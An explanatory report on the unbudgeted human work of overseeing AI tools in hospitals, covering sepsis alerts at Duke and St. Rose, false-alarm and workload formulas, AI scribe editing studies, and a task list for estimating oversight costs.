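# The labour cost of overseeing deployed AI, and who pays it

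## What oversight work is and why budgets miss it

Oversight work is all the human work that keeps a deployed AI system's output safe and usable. Staff review the cases a system flags, correct the text it drafts, investigate the cases it missed, monitor its performance, and update the system or the procedures around it. Any organisation that puts AI into daily use takes on some of this work. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, which use prediction models to warn staff of patients at risk and, more recently, language models to draft notes and handover documents. Oversight work seldom has its own budget line, and few studies estimate its cost.

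### One alert and the people who handle it

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, describes an alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse there for 14 years, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine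 instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

The three people who dealt with that alert were already on shift, so the episode would have added nothing to the payroll. It is unclear whether the alert was wrong, because Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis. The danger came from the treatment that the protocol called for after an alert. Someone has to judge how to respond even when an alert is correct.

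The Colorado Sun describes a remote centre at UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, where intensive-care nurses work around the clock, each watching data from as many as 500 patients. When an alert arrives, the nurse can open the patient's chart, look into the room through a camera and decide whether to contact the bedside staff or a special team. UCHealth has posts for this screening, so at least part of the work appears on its payroll, whereas at St. Rose whoever was standing nearby had to make the same kind of judgement.

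### What counts as oversight work

An estimate of oversight work should exclude the work of building the model before deployment, the work and licence fee involved in buying it, and professional work that would exist without any AI. The last of these is the hardest to separate. A useful test is to ask which tasks would disappear or take less time if the system were switched off. Hart would have examined the woman anyway, and a physician would have treated her blood pressure, but the dispute over the fluids came from the alert.

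In *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a review centred on twelve deployments, Wang and Wang (2026) warn against attributing all routine professional work to AI. In Shanghai, for example, physicians check and approve test orders that a system generates before the consultation. The fact that they do this checking does not establish that they work longer than they did when they wrote the orders themselves.

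The idea that automation leaves work behind is much older than these systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in process plants and on flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and step in, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. Bainbridge pointed to vigilance research showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which little happens. In one experiment Bainbridge cited, operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later look at three fields that depend on technology, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable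 but the ironies remained. Monitoring was a recognised part of the job for Bainbridge's operators, whereas a ward nurse takes it on alongside a full load of patients.

### False alarms, misses and drift

How much oversight work a system creates depends partly on its errors. Suppose a hospital runs a warning system on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition it warns of.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
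|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive, or false alarm, is a case the system flags that does not have the problem. There are 90 in the table. A false negative, or miss, is a case with the problem that the system does not flag. There are 20. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the problem that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of cases without the problem that the system does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90 percent.

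To work out how many alerts will be real, a ward manager needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases, which can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone. In this example the PPV is 80 of 170, or 47 percent. Dividing 1 by the PPV gives the number needed to evaluate, which is the number of alerts staff must review to find one true case, here about 2.1. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, described a similar rate to Scientific American, estimating that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. This is one nurse's impression, and Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and monitors them continuously. Mitchell also says hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert.

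PPV also depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 16 true alerts and 98 false ones. The PPV would drop to 14 percent, and staff would review about seven alerts for each true one.

Staff see false positives as alerts on a screen, but a miss produces no alert, so it can go unnoticed until somebody looks for it or the patient gets worse. This makes misses easy to overlook when a system declines through drift, a change in performance after deployment because patients, data, equipment or practice have changed. At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, an algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts doctors to talk with them about treatment and end-of-life wishes. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a KFF Health News report, says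 a routine check found that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the covid-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of the decline, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt that conversation with patients who needed it.

If the sensitivity in the table fell from 80 to 73 percent, misses would rise from 20 to 27 and alerts would fall from 170 to 163. The people answering alerts would have slightly less work, although the system had become less sensitive.

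### Three levels of cost

Wang and Wang distinguish three levels at which a study can measure oversight. Observed work is the tasks people do. Labour value is what their time is worth, usually hours multiplied by a wage. Cash cost is the money the organisation spends.

One of their twelve deployments has figures at every level, though its task is writing rather than answering alerts. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers three hospitals in Taiwan that connected Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to their nursing records in October 2024. The model drafts the document that tells the next shift about each patient, and a nurse reviews, revises and confirms it. The mean time per document was 3.45 to 4.32 minutes before the change, depending on the hospital and shift, and 1.17 to 2.54 minutes afterwards. Chen and colleagues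 estimated that this saved 474 to 981 hours a month across the three hospitals. They valued an hour of nursing at US$10, so the time saved was worth US$4,740 to US$9,810 a month. The fees for the model were between US$1,871 and US$2,464.

Subtracting the fees leaves what Chen and colleagues call a net labour value of US$2,276 to US$7,939 a month. They add that the freed time does not directly save money unless the hospitals reduce staffing or overtime. If staffing and overtime stayed the same, the fees raised the hospitals' costs.

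On paper, the saving equals three to six full-time posts, but spread across the roughly 1,850 nurses working shifts at the three hospitals, it comes to between 15 and 32 minutes per nurse per month. The true saving may well be larger, because Chen and colleagues multiplied the minutes saved by the number of inpatients, counting each patient once a month, although nurses write a new document for a patient at successive shifts. The October log holds about 107,000 documents. If each took 63 seconds less, the average from the study's statistical model, the total would approach 1,900 hours, or roughly an hour per nurse. Even then, a manager could not cancel a shift, because the hour is saved about a minute at a time over the month.

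Saved time affects a hospital's finances only when it changes overtime, staffing or the number of patients treated, and the same is true of lost time. When one of Mitchell's colleagues leaves a high-risk patient to check a false alarm, the wage bill stays the same. The patient loses whatever care the nurse would otherwise have given, which economists call an opportunity cost. That loss shows up in the accounts only if such interruptions add up to paid overtime, an extra hire or fewer patients treated. Oversight work can therefore take a lot of time while adding almost nothing to cash spending, at least for a while.

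Researchers have documented the tasks involved in oversight much more fully than their cost. All twelve deployments in Wang and Wang's review have evidence of observed work. Only the Taiwanese study put a value on the labour, and only two deployments have any cash figures or spending categories, which are partial in both cases.

### Why the work goes uncounted

*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and these indicators change with the setting. A hospital manager's indicators are likely to be payroll, staffing rosters and software usage logs, and oversight work leaves little trace in any of them.

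Budgets miss oversight work partly because it comes in small pieces shared among many people. The charge nurse, Hart and the physician each gave a few minutes to the sepsis alert. Technical staff who check the model's performance may belong to another department with its own budget. Wang and Wang observe that treating monitoring as general IT overhead can hide whether the existing staff have the capacity for it.

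Oversight work also looks like the job these people already had. When a nurse examines a patient because of an alert, an observer could not distinguish this from the nurse's usual work, and even the nurse may not separate the two. *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue in which Star and Strauss published their article, remarks that practitioners are not always aware of their own expertise and how it functions. Asking staff how long they spend on oversight is therefore an imperfect way to measure it.

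Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, described to Scientific American a situation like the experiment Bainbridge cited. Her unit tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs and sent alerts. Beebe kept watching her patients as before and also followed up the device's alerts, often finding nothing. UC Davis piloted the device for about a year and decided against it, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Neither Beebe nor the hospital said how many hours nurses spent answering the alerts.

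Software logs mostly measure time at the moment of use. In the Taiwanese hospitals, the logged time runs from when a nurse clicks the handover button to when the nurse clicks "Confirm". That interval includes a good deal of oversight, since nurses revised between 51 and 86 percent of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. It leaves out the hospitals' routine audits of records, any later work on the model's instructions, and the time a nurse on the next shift might spend correcting a missed error. Claims of savings can also leave out oversight work. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent named Sofiya telephones patients before heart procedures, and the director of the unit credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A Mount Sinai nurse, Denash Forbes, told the city council that nurses must still check Sofiya's work. Scientific American does not say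 how many hours the checking takes.

A hospital could collect better indicators. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the time from each alert to the bedside reassessment and the share of alerts that nobody documents as closed. It also recommends including bedside nurses in the regular case reviews, because they can spot faulty data and mismatches with the ward's routine that do not appear in a model's performance statistics.

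Economists can hardly add up oversight costs that hospitals do not record. Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues (2026) reviewed 117 economic evaluations of medical AI in *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the evaluations reported that the technology saved money or was cost-effective, but only 28 percent included implementation costs and 57 percent reported operating costs. Even the 57 percent may overstate how many counted staff costs, since an evaluation can report operating costs without them. The operating cost in the Taiwanese study, for example, consists of the model's fees. About 63 percent of the evaluations dealt with systems at levels 4 to 5 on a nine-level scale of readiness, with little testing in real clinics. Analysts cannot time the routine oversight of a tool that is not yet in routine use, so they have to assume a figure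 or leave it out.

Radiology, where AI reads medical images, shows the same pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* reports on a review of 31 studies, nearly all of which found their tools cost-effective. Fewer than half counted the cost of adoption, and only one followed outcomes over the long term. Morse, Bagley and Shah (2020), in *Estimate the hidden deployment cost of predictive models to improve patient care*, called deployment cost an underappreciated barrier to the success of predictive models. Part of the trouble is that there is little guidance on how to cost the introduction of digital tools in health care, as Donovan, Abell and colleagues (2023) found in *Implementation costs of hospital-based computerised decision support systems*. Where hospitals had costed decision-support software, labour was the largest cost category.

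## Listing the tasks that appear after a system goes live

An estimator has to list the oversight tasks before timing and pricing them. One way is to follow a single output, such as an alert or a draft note, from the moment the system produces it until the last person has finished with it, recording each time someone reads it, passes it on, changes it or acts on it, along with that person's job title. Some tasks, such as training new staff or checking that patient data still reach the model, are not tied to a single output, so the estimator has to ask technical staff and managers about them. The estimator then asks whether each task would disappear or shrink without the AI, and removes those that would not, because they are ordinary care.

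A hospital's written procedure provides a first draft of the task list, but it describes the work as the designers imagined it, and staff often add their own steps.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

On 5 November 2018, the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model that estimates every hour how likely each adult patient is to develop sepsis. An earlier warning system at Duke had worn staff out. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), written by the team behind Sepsis Watch, reports that the earlier system produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients and that staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) gives a lower figure, with nurses dismissing 63.4 percent of alerts. The Sepsis Watch team did not want to send more alerts to the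 same people, so it gave the screening to rapid response nurses, critical care nurses who look after patients all over the hospital.

The nurse received alerts on a tablet. A red card meant that the model estimated a patient's risk of sepsis at above 60 percent, and a black card meant that the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, which the software checked every five minutes. For each red or black card, the nurse telephoned the attending physician, the senior emergency doctor responsible for the patient. The nurse had no authority to diagnose or treat sepsis. If the doctor saw no need for treatment, the nurse moved the card to a list of screened patients. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed it, the nurse moved the card to a treatment list, wrote a note in the patient's record and tracked whether emergency staff completed the tests and gave the drugs due within three and six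 hours. At the end of a 12-hour shift, the nurse handed the tablet to a colleague.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that on an average day about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk. That makes about 21 calls a day, or about ten a shift. At the threshold for a red card, the positive predictive value was 20 percent, so nurses would have to review five red cards to find one true case.

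Interviews and more than 30 hours of observation revealed another step, which the designers had not specified. Before calling, the nurses left the app, opened the patient's full record and read it so they could answer the doctor's questions. One interviewee called this "due diligence". If it took three minutes a patient, which is only a guess, 21 patients would add about an hour of nursing time a day. For internal accounting, the team estimated its own time on the project at about 8,000 hours, not counting students and other trainees. Most of that went into designing, building and introducing the system. Neither paper has a comparable figure for the nurses' calls and chart reading.

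Other tasks did not involve handling individual alerts. Duke created a full-time post to work with frontline staff and the departments affected by the new procedure. A governance committee met monthly and reviewed individual cases in which diagnosis or treatment had failed. The implementation team sent out weekly reports, and the developers kept a 55-inch screen in their office showing what the model was doing. Nurses started using a standard paper form alongside the tablet.

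### Repair work

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who had studied the project before its launch, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call much of what the nurses did "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a report for the research institute Data & Society. They argue that a new system breaks social arrangements when it enters a workplace, and that people have to repair them before the system is useful. These arrangements determine who normally speaks to whom, who may question whom, and how news about a patient travels.

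At Duke, rapid response nurses had previously had little contact with emergency physicians. Now a nurse had to telephone one of them about a patient the nurse had not seen, because of a score that came without reasons. Doctors did not see the app, and in the first weeks some did not know about the scheme. A call like that can easily sound like a challenge to the doctor's judgement, so the nurses had to think about how to raise a score with someone above them in the hierarchy and keep the conversation friendly. Sociologists call this emotional labour, which means managing one's own and other people's feelings as part of a job. Data & Society's *disruption and repair*, a talk with two of the Duke staff involved, recounts that the nurses also drew on what they knew of the team's schedules.

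An estimate of labour cost depends on whether a repair is finished or ongoing. At first the rapid response nurse passed treatment reminders to a charge nurse, who was supposed to relay them to the bedside nurse. The messages needed a more direct route, so the team had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse instead. That change was finished after some meetings and retraining, so it belongs with the cost of introducing the system. Reading the chart before a call continues for as long as the system runs, so it is part of the running cost.

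Elish and Watkins go further, writing that innovation driven by technology "will always require corresponding repair work" (quoted in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary). Their study of one hospital cannot show that this is always true, but a planner should still allow for some repair work unless somebody has looked and found none.

The effort may also be well spent. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) notes that managers at Duke credited Sepsis Watch with dramatically better care for patients with sepsis, although the pilot's results were not yet out.

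### Finding the work that nobody reports

Shadowing, in which a researcher follows staff through their shifts, is a good way to find steps like the chart reading, provided it happens after launch. Elish spent about 15 hours observing at Duke and 20 hours interviewing before the launch, and heard a great deal about alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alarms when there are too many. Nobody could have seen the chart reading then, because the nurses started doing it only once they had calls to make. An observer also sees only the rooms and shifts they attend, so they will probably miss a task that comes up once a month or falls to a data engineer in another building.

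Some of the work is invisible even to an observer, who would see only someone opening and closing a record. *Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare*, a 2022 perspective article, describes a nurse coordinator who reviews a model's list of patients with possible advanced heart failure. The model had flagged one patient after five hospital stays. The coordinator dismissed the flag because the stays were related to covid-19 or time on life support, and the patient had recovered.

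Interviews reveal such reasons, along with unseen tasks. When the coordinator's team accepts a flag, a nurse finds the patient's current doctor, contacts them and, if the doctor agrees to a referral, arranges the appointment. A nurse also records each patient's correct disease stage, and the team uses those labels to measure the model's performance. A technical department could easily report that its monitoring takes very little time, because a nurse in the clinic supplies the data.

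People are much better at explaining what they do than at estimating how long it takes, so in a time-and-motion study an observer times each activity as it happens. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* used this method to study an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Documentation took 0.8 minutes less with the scribe (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 1.5 minutes), and consultations stayed the same length. Clinicians chose the sessions in which they used it, which could have skewed the comparison, though the mix and number of patients were similar. Timing is laborious and covers only the activities and people under observation, so it would miss a secretary's corrections to the note the next day.

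### Counting edits at UCI Health

Software logs cover far more cases than an observer can, and they cost little to collect. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes at UCI Health in California with the clinicians' final versions. The sample covered 200 consultations, 73 clinicians and 33 specialties. A program that aligns two texts word by word found 1,804 edits: 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements.

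Eight coders then sorted the edited passages by subject. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40 percent of them, symptoms in 30 percent and medication in 27 percent, while 7 percent involved tone or the degree of certainty. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the draft or the final version was correct, but clinicians were evidently changing medical content as well as wording.

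The 1,804 edits would take 2.5 hours at five seconds each and 15 hours at 30 seconds each, and the data give no reason to prefer either estimate. A doctor can change "due to" to "likely due to" in a moment, but may have checked a test result first. Deleting a whole paragraph can be quicker than correcting a dose. Edits also don't record reading time, so a clinician who reads a draft carefully and finds nothing wrong appears to have done no work. The sample includes only notes with edits, so its average of nine edits per note does not apply to every note the scribes draft. Even an exact measure of editing time would need to be compared with the time clinicians spend writing and revising notes without AI.

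The reasons for an edit also matter, because an edit log counts corrections of the AI's errors together with additions that a clinician would have made anyway. Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 UCI clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. In one case the AI scribe had attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient, and correcting that is work the AI created. Twenty-five mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. A surgeon who adds the weeks of physical therapy that an insurer wants to see would have had to write them in any note.

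In the interviews, clinicians also described work that the log doesn't record. They said their findings aloud during an examination so that the scribe would pick them up, for instance naming the arm that had a rash. Some recapped the whole plan at the end of the visit. This may save editing later, but it takes up time with the patient. Nearly all the interviewees had used the tool for more than 50 visits, so people who tried it and gave up had little chance to explain why.

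### Two kinds of scribe in England

The tasks also depend on how a product connects to the hospital's other software. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, studied a pilot in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. They interviewed 45 people and observed 16 hours of consultations. Some clinicians used a standalone scribe on a mobile phone, some used one built into the electronic health record, and some had tried both.

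With the standalone scribe, clinicians checked the draft and then copied and pasted it into the patient's record. One clinician also copied the patient's history, medication and test results from the record into the scribe. The scribe was quick to adopt, but the copying had to be repeated for every patient.

The integrated product needed more work before anyone could use it. The supplier and health staff had to develop and validate templates that would work across different clinics, and one manager estimated that set-up took three months or more. A clinician who wanted to change a template had to wait for the supplier to validate and test it. After each consultation, clinicians also cut surplus detail and added what the scribe had left out, such as doses, prescription numbers and reimbursement codes. Medical secretaries did some of this editing, so a study that timed only doctors would have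 undercounted it.

One general practitioner described extra work that came even later, at the patient's next appointment. Reading the AI scribe's account of the previous visit took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the doctor's own brief notes. The next appointment may be with a different doctor, and few people would think to attribute the extra time to the scribe.

Cresswell and colleagues hoped to compare the time staff spent before and after they started using the scribe, but participants could not give reliable estimates. The comparison between the products is also loose, because many participants already knew the standalone scribe and the pilot was too short to show whether the benefits of integration would justify the work.

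### What recurs across twelve deployments

Wang and Wang looked for patterns across hospitals. In August and September 2026 they searched for English and Chinese publications on AI in documentation, scheduling, patient flow and similar operations. This scope excludes diagnostic alerts like those at Duke. The core of their review is fifteen reports, covering twelve deployments, that each describe a system in real use, at least one task or responsibility after deployment, and who carried it. Eight other records supplied context. They started with seven core deployments and changed their selection during revision, and they do not claim to have found every relevant study.

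Checking or correcting the output is the most common task. It falls to nurses in Taiwan, therapists in Japan, physicians in Shanghai and, in an Israeli paediatric department, the chief residents who review the duty roster. Five of the twelve entries describe monitoring or maintenance, including one on weekly reviews at UW Health in Wisconsin. Technical staff, managers and suppliers do much of that work. At a government hospital in Southeast Asia, department representatives kept a chatbot's information up to date on top of their existing jobs, while the implementation team handled approvals, training and licences.

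Wang and Wang's main finding is that the evidence that this work exists is far stronger than the evidence of what it costs. Their selection criteria partly explain this. The core group included only deployments with at least one reported task, so all twelve were bound to show some work, and the review cannot be used to estimate how common such work is in hospitals generally. The shortage of cost data is more informative, because studies could qualify without it. As in Shanghai, the tasks do not necessarily mean a heavier workload. A controlled German study of documentation kept its senior doctors' review and found no significant increase in revisions.

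### A task list to start from

To scale an estimate up or down, a hospital needs to know which tasks grow with use. Calls at Duke rise with the number of alerts, while a monthly committee meeting takes about the same time however busy the month was. Carrying the tablet depends partly on use. A nurse has to have it on every shift even if no alert comes, but the team considered four high-risk alerts an hour the limit for one nurse. Above that, the hospital would presumably need a second nurse.

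The table below lists the tasks from these cases, plus the investigation of misses. A hospital can delete the rows that do not apply and use its own job titles.

| Task | Trigger | Who does it | Grows with volume or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's record and judge the alert | An alert | Rapid response, ward or clinic nurse | Grows with alerts |
| Contact the responsible clinician and agree what to do | An alert that needs a second opinion | Nurse and physician | Grows with alerts |
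| Be available to receive alerts | Start of a shift | Nurse | Fixed per shift until one person can no longer cope |
| Track the response and document it | A confirmed case | Nurse | Grows with confirmed cases |
| Check and correct a draft | A new draft | Clinician or secretary | Grows with drafts |
| Copy text between systems | A draft from a standalone product | Clinician or secretary | Grows with drafts |
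| Say findings aloud or recap for the scribe | A recorded visit | Clinician | Grows with visits |
| Read longer notes at a later visit | The patient's return | Whichever clinician sees the patient | Grows with return visits |
| Investigate a missed case | A complaint, audit or bad outcome | Clinicians and quality staff | Grows with misses found, plus a fixed amount for routine searches |
| Record the correct answer for performance checks | A reviewed case | Nurse or physician | Grows with cases sampled |
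| Update templates, content and procedures | A change in forms, services or rules | Department staff, technical staff and supplier | Mostly fixed per template or department |
| Train users | A new employee or software version | Educators, managers and the users themselves | Grows with staff numbers and turnover |
| Check data feeds and model performance | A daily or weekly schedule, or a fault | Technical staff | Mostly fixed, plus time for each fault |
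| Prepare reports and hold oversight meetings | A weekly or monthly schedule | Managers, clinicians and technical staff | Mostly fixed |
| Manage licences and the supplier | A renewal, a fault or a change in use | Technical staff, managers and finance staff | Partly fixed, partly grows with users |

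## Estimating the time spent on false alarms

The total time spent judging alerts, the first task in the table, depends heavily on how many there are. A hospital can work out that number from the system's accuracy and the share of patients who have the condition. It also needs to know how long one review takes, which is much harder to find out.

### The workload formula

The main formula is:

Hours of review = cases × share flagged × minutes per review ÷ 60

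Cases are the patients, scans or documents that the system examines in a given period. The share flagged is the proportion of them that produce an alert. It has two parts, since a system flags some cases that have the condition and some that do not:

Share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the condition. The term before the plus sign gives the true alerts and the term after it gives the false alarms, so an estimator who wants only the cost of false alarms can use the second term.

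In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system flags 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 17 percent, which produces 170 alerts. At five minutes each, staff would spend about 14 hours reviewing them, including 7.5 hours on false alarms. The accuracy of the sensitivity figure depends on how thoroughly someone searches for missed cases, which takes additional time.

### Why a rare condition produces mostly false alarms

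The PPV falls as a condition becomes rarer, even for a very good model. If 1 percent of 10,000 patients have a condition, a model with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would flag 95 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are not, so only 16 percent of its alerts would be true.

If no patients had the condition, the model would still produce 500 false alerts. Specificity therefore sets a minimum workload, however few patients are ill. For half the alerts to be true, the model's specificity would have to be just over 99 percent.

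Studies often summarise a model's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model with an excellent AUC can still produce mostly false alarms if the condition is rare, because the AUC does not depend on how common the condition is.

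*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) examined an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, using 61,704 head scans from a practice whose radiologists read images remotely. The tool had a sensitivity of 75.6 percent and a specificity of 92.1 percent, according to Rad AI's *Enhancing Radiology Efficiency with AI*, a company blog post about the study. Its PPV was only 21.1 percent. Those three figures imply that about 2.7 percent of the scans showed a bleed. At that rate, the tool would raise about 770 false alarms and 200 true ones per 10,000 scans.

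### The Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems

Epic Systems, a US maker of health record software, released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The model gives each adult in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. An encounter is one visit or stay, so a patient who comes twice counts twice. To compare the systems, they chose an alert threshold for each that flagged 60 percent of sepsis cases before onset. At those thresholds, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged encounters involved sepsis. The last column below applies the workload formula to their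 results.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Specificity | PPV | Flagged per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 188 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 151 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 79 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 50 |

Michigan would have nearly four times as many reviews per 1,000 encounters as MetroHealth, even though both use the same product at the same sensitivity. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, which should have lowered its PPV, but its higher specificity more than offset this. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, and less well in specialist centres with complicated cases. Accuracy varied between these health systems even though each had tuned the model to its own past patients, so a hospital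 that bases its staffing on another's accuracy figures could easily get it wrong.

The Michigan data cover 32,642 encounters between 11 November 2024 and 11 March 2025. The share flagged is:

0.041 × 0.60 + 0.959 × 0.17 = 0.0246 + 0.1630 = 0.188

The 60 percent setting would flag about 19 percent of encounters, or roughly 6,125 in four months and 50 a day. About 800 of them would involve sepsis and 5,320 would be false alarms. This estimate assumes one review per flagged encounter and is not a count of the alerts that Michigan's staff received.

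In this calculation, the number of alerts depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. Changing specificity by one percentage point changes the total over the four months by 313 alerts, while the same change in sensitivity changes it by 13. An estimator with limited time should therefore focus on getting the specificity right.

The PPV may be slightly too high, because the study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do that. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version went live, so the effect was probably small.

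Michigan and the other three health systems were already using the first version of Epic's model, and the new version had a higher PPV at all four. When sensitivity stays the same, doubling the PPV halves the number of alerts, so an upgrade like this should reduce the review work. Whether 50 reviews a day adds work depends on what the hospital was doing before.

### How long one review takes

Published times vary widely, partly because "reviewing an alert" can mean anything from closing a pop-up to examining a patient. At the short end, *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 pop-up alerts, or just under five seconds each.

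In *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring*, participants reviewed alerts about patients monitored remotely at home. They spent about 30 seconds on each alert, whether a simple or a more advanced algorithm had produced it. The advanced algorithm produced fewer alerts, which reduced the average total review time from 149 minutes to 80.

*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* timed primary care doctors from their software logs. In the five minutes after opening an alert, they spent an average of 106 seconds on the patient concerned. The median was 64 seconds, so a minority of long reviews pulled up the average. The five-minute cut-off would have reduced the recorded times of the longest reviews.

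None of these studies timed a nurse responding to an AI sepsis alert. The closest figure comes from a protocol in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, which gives a nurse five minutes to complete a first assessment after an electronic alert. This is a target, so the actual time could be shorter or longer. The table applies the five-minute target, and an assumed 15 minutes for a bedside examination and a discussion with a doctor, to Michigan's 6,125 flagged encounters.

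| Time per review | Where the figure comes from | Hours in four months | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Hospital pop-up alerts | 8.5 | 4 minutes |
| 30 seconds | Simulated home monitoring | 51 | 25 minutes |
| 106 seconds | Primary care software logs | 180 | 1.5 hours |
| 5 minutes | Target in a sepsis protocol | 510 | 4.2 hours |
| 15 minutes | Assumption | 1,531 | 12.7 hours |

If false alarms take as long to review as true alerts, they account for 87 percent of the hours in every row. At five minutes a review, the total is about 1,540 hours a year, or most of a full-time post of 1,800 hours. At 15 minutes, the work would require about two and a half posts. Review time is much more uncertain than the number of alerts, so timing even a few dozen real reviews would improve the estimate more than further work on the model's accuracy.

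Many hospitals will need to use the formula more than once, because several people handle the same alert. Suppose a Michigan nurse spent five minutes on each of the 50 daily alerts and telephoned a doctor about ten of them. If each call lasted three minutes, the calls would take half an hour of the nurse's day and half an hour of doctors' time. The doctors' time costs more per hour and may come out of another department's budget.

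The formula also counts the full length of each review, whereas oversight work includes only the extra time the AI causes. The brain-bleed study comes closer to measuring that extra time. Radiologists have to read every scan anyway, and Rad AI reports that they took over a minute longer on falsely flagged scans than on unremarkable ones. With 770 false alarms per 10,000 scans, that is at least 13 extra hours. Some of those scans would have taken longer than usual even without the AI, because features that cause false alarms, such as calcium deposits, can also slow down a radiologist.

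### Counting patients or counting alerts

So far each patient has counted once, but a model that updates its score every 15 minutes can flag the same person many times. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold as a separate alert, and treated it as true only if sepsis began within the next four hours. Staff would then have to review 24 to 69 alerts for each true one, depending on the health system. The range was 21 to 35 with a 12-hour limit, and 4 to 8 with the whole hospital stay.

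Michigan had the highest figure, at four hours. The published range of scores per patient there implies an average of at least 100, so the model produced more than three million scores in the four months. About 4 percent were above the threshold, and sending each of those to a nurse would have meant roughly 1,000 alerts a day instead of 50.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of counting on the same patients. It used 31,951 hospitalisations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area, where the model was running but staff did not see its scores. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 percent of the hospitalisations.

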